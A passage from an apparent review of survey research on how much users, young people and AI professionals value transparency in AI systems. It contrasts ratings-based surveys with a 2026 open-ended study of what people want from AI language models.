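| Importance of users' control over their data | 4.09 | 4.46 | 4.40 |
| Transparency of current AI systems | 2.41 | 1.96 | 2.12 |

All three groups thought transparency about data use was important and that current systems did badly at it. The end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues also said that many of the features were missing.

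Even the AI professionals gave current transparency a low score, whereas 53% of the builders in the other survey said it met their needs very well. Both results can be true if professionals find the information they need for their own work but think companies tell the public too little. The samples also differ, since two thirds of these professionals were researchers. Barthwal and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers for a privacy survey through schools, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who care about privacy.

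Participants also rated an item on whether more transparency would increase users' trust. Young people gave it 3.09, while both adult groups gave it more than 4. The paper discusses these scores as trust in AI systems, so it's unclear how participants understood the item. If they took it literally, young people want to know what happens to their data even though many doubt that knowing would make them trust the system.

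These results don't rule out a subtler version of the idea. People may regard transparency as a basic requirement without believing that companies meet it. They would then choose between products on other grounds but reject any that were too secretive. Market researchers use the Kano method to identify such must-have features, but Chapman and Callegaro (2022) doubt its validity and find that it may be unreliable with fewer than 200 people. None of the surveys described so far tested transparency in this way, so this version remains conjecture.

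### When people write their own list

These explanations all depend on transparency ranking low, but its rank also depends on who writes the list. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI language model should behave, without a list of principles to choose from. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories.

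| What people asked for | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% |
| Interpretability | 19% |
| Responsibility | 4% |
| Privacy | 2% |

This appears to reverse the German order, with interpretability far ahead of responsibility and privacy. But the interpretability category mostly contains requests for short answers that are easy to understand. Only some people asked the model to be open about its methods or sources. The question also concerned the model's behaviour, which includes how clearly it writes, so participants had little reason to mention things a model doesn't control, such as paying compensation or deciding how long a company keeps people's data.

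The answers were also hard to categorise, and two people who independently sorted a tenth of them agreed only moderately. Many requests that other surveys would count as transparency, such as that the model should "always cite its sources", fell under truthfulness. Requests to admit uncertainty were split between truthfulness and interpretability. The people who made these requests wanted true answers, and asked for sources and admissions of uncertainty to help recognise them.
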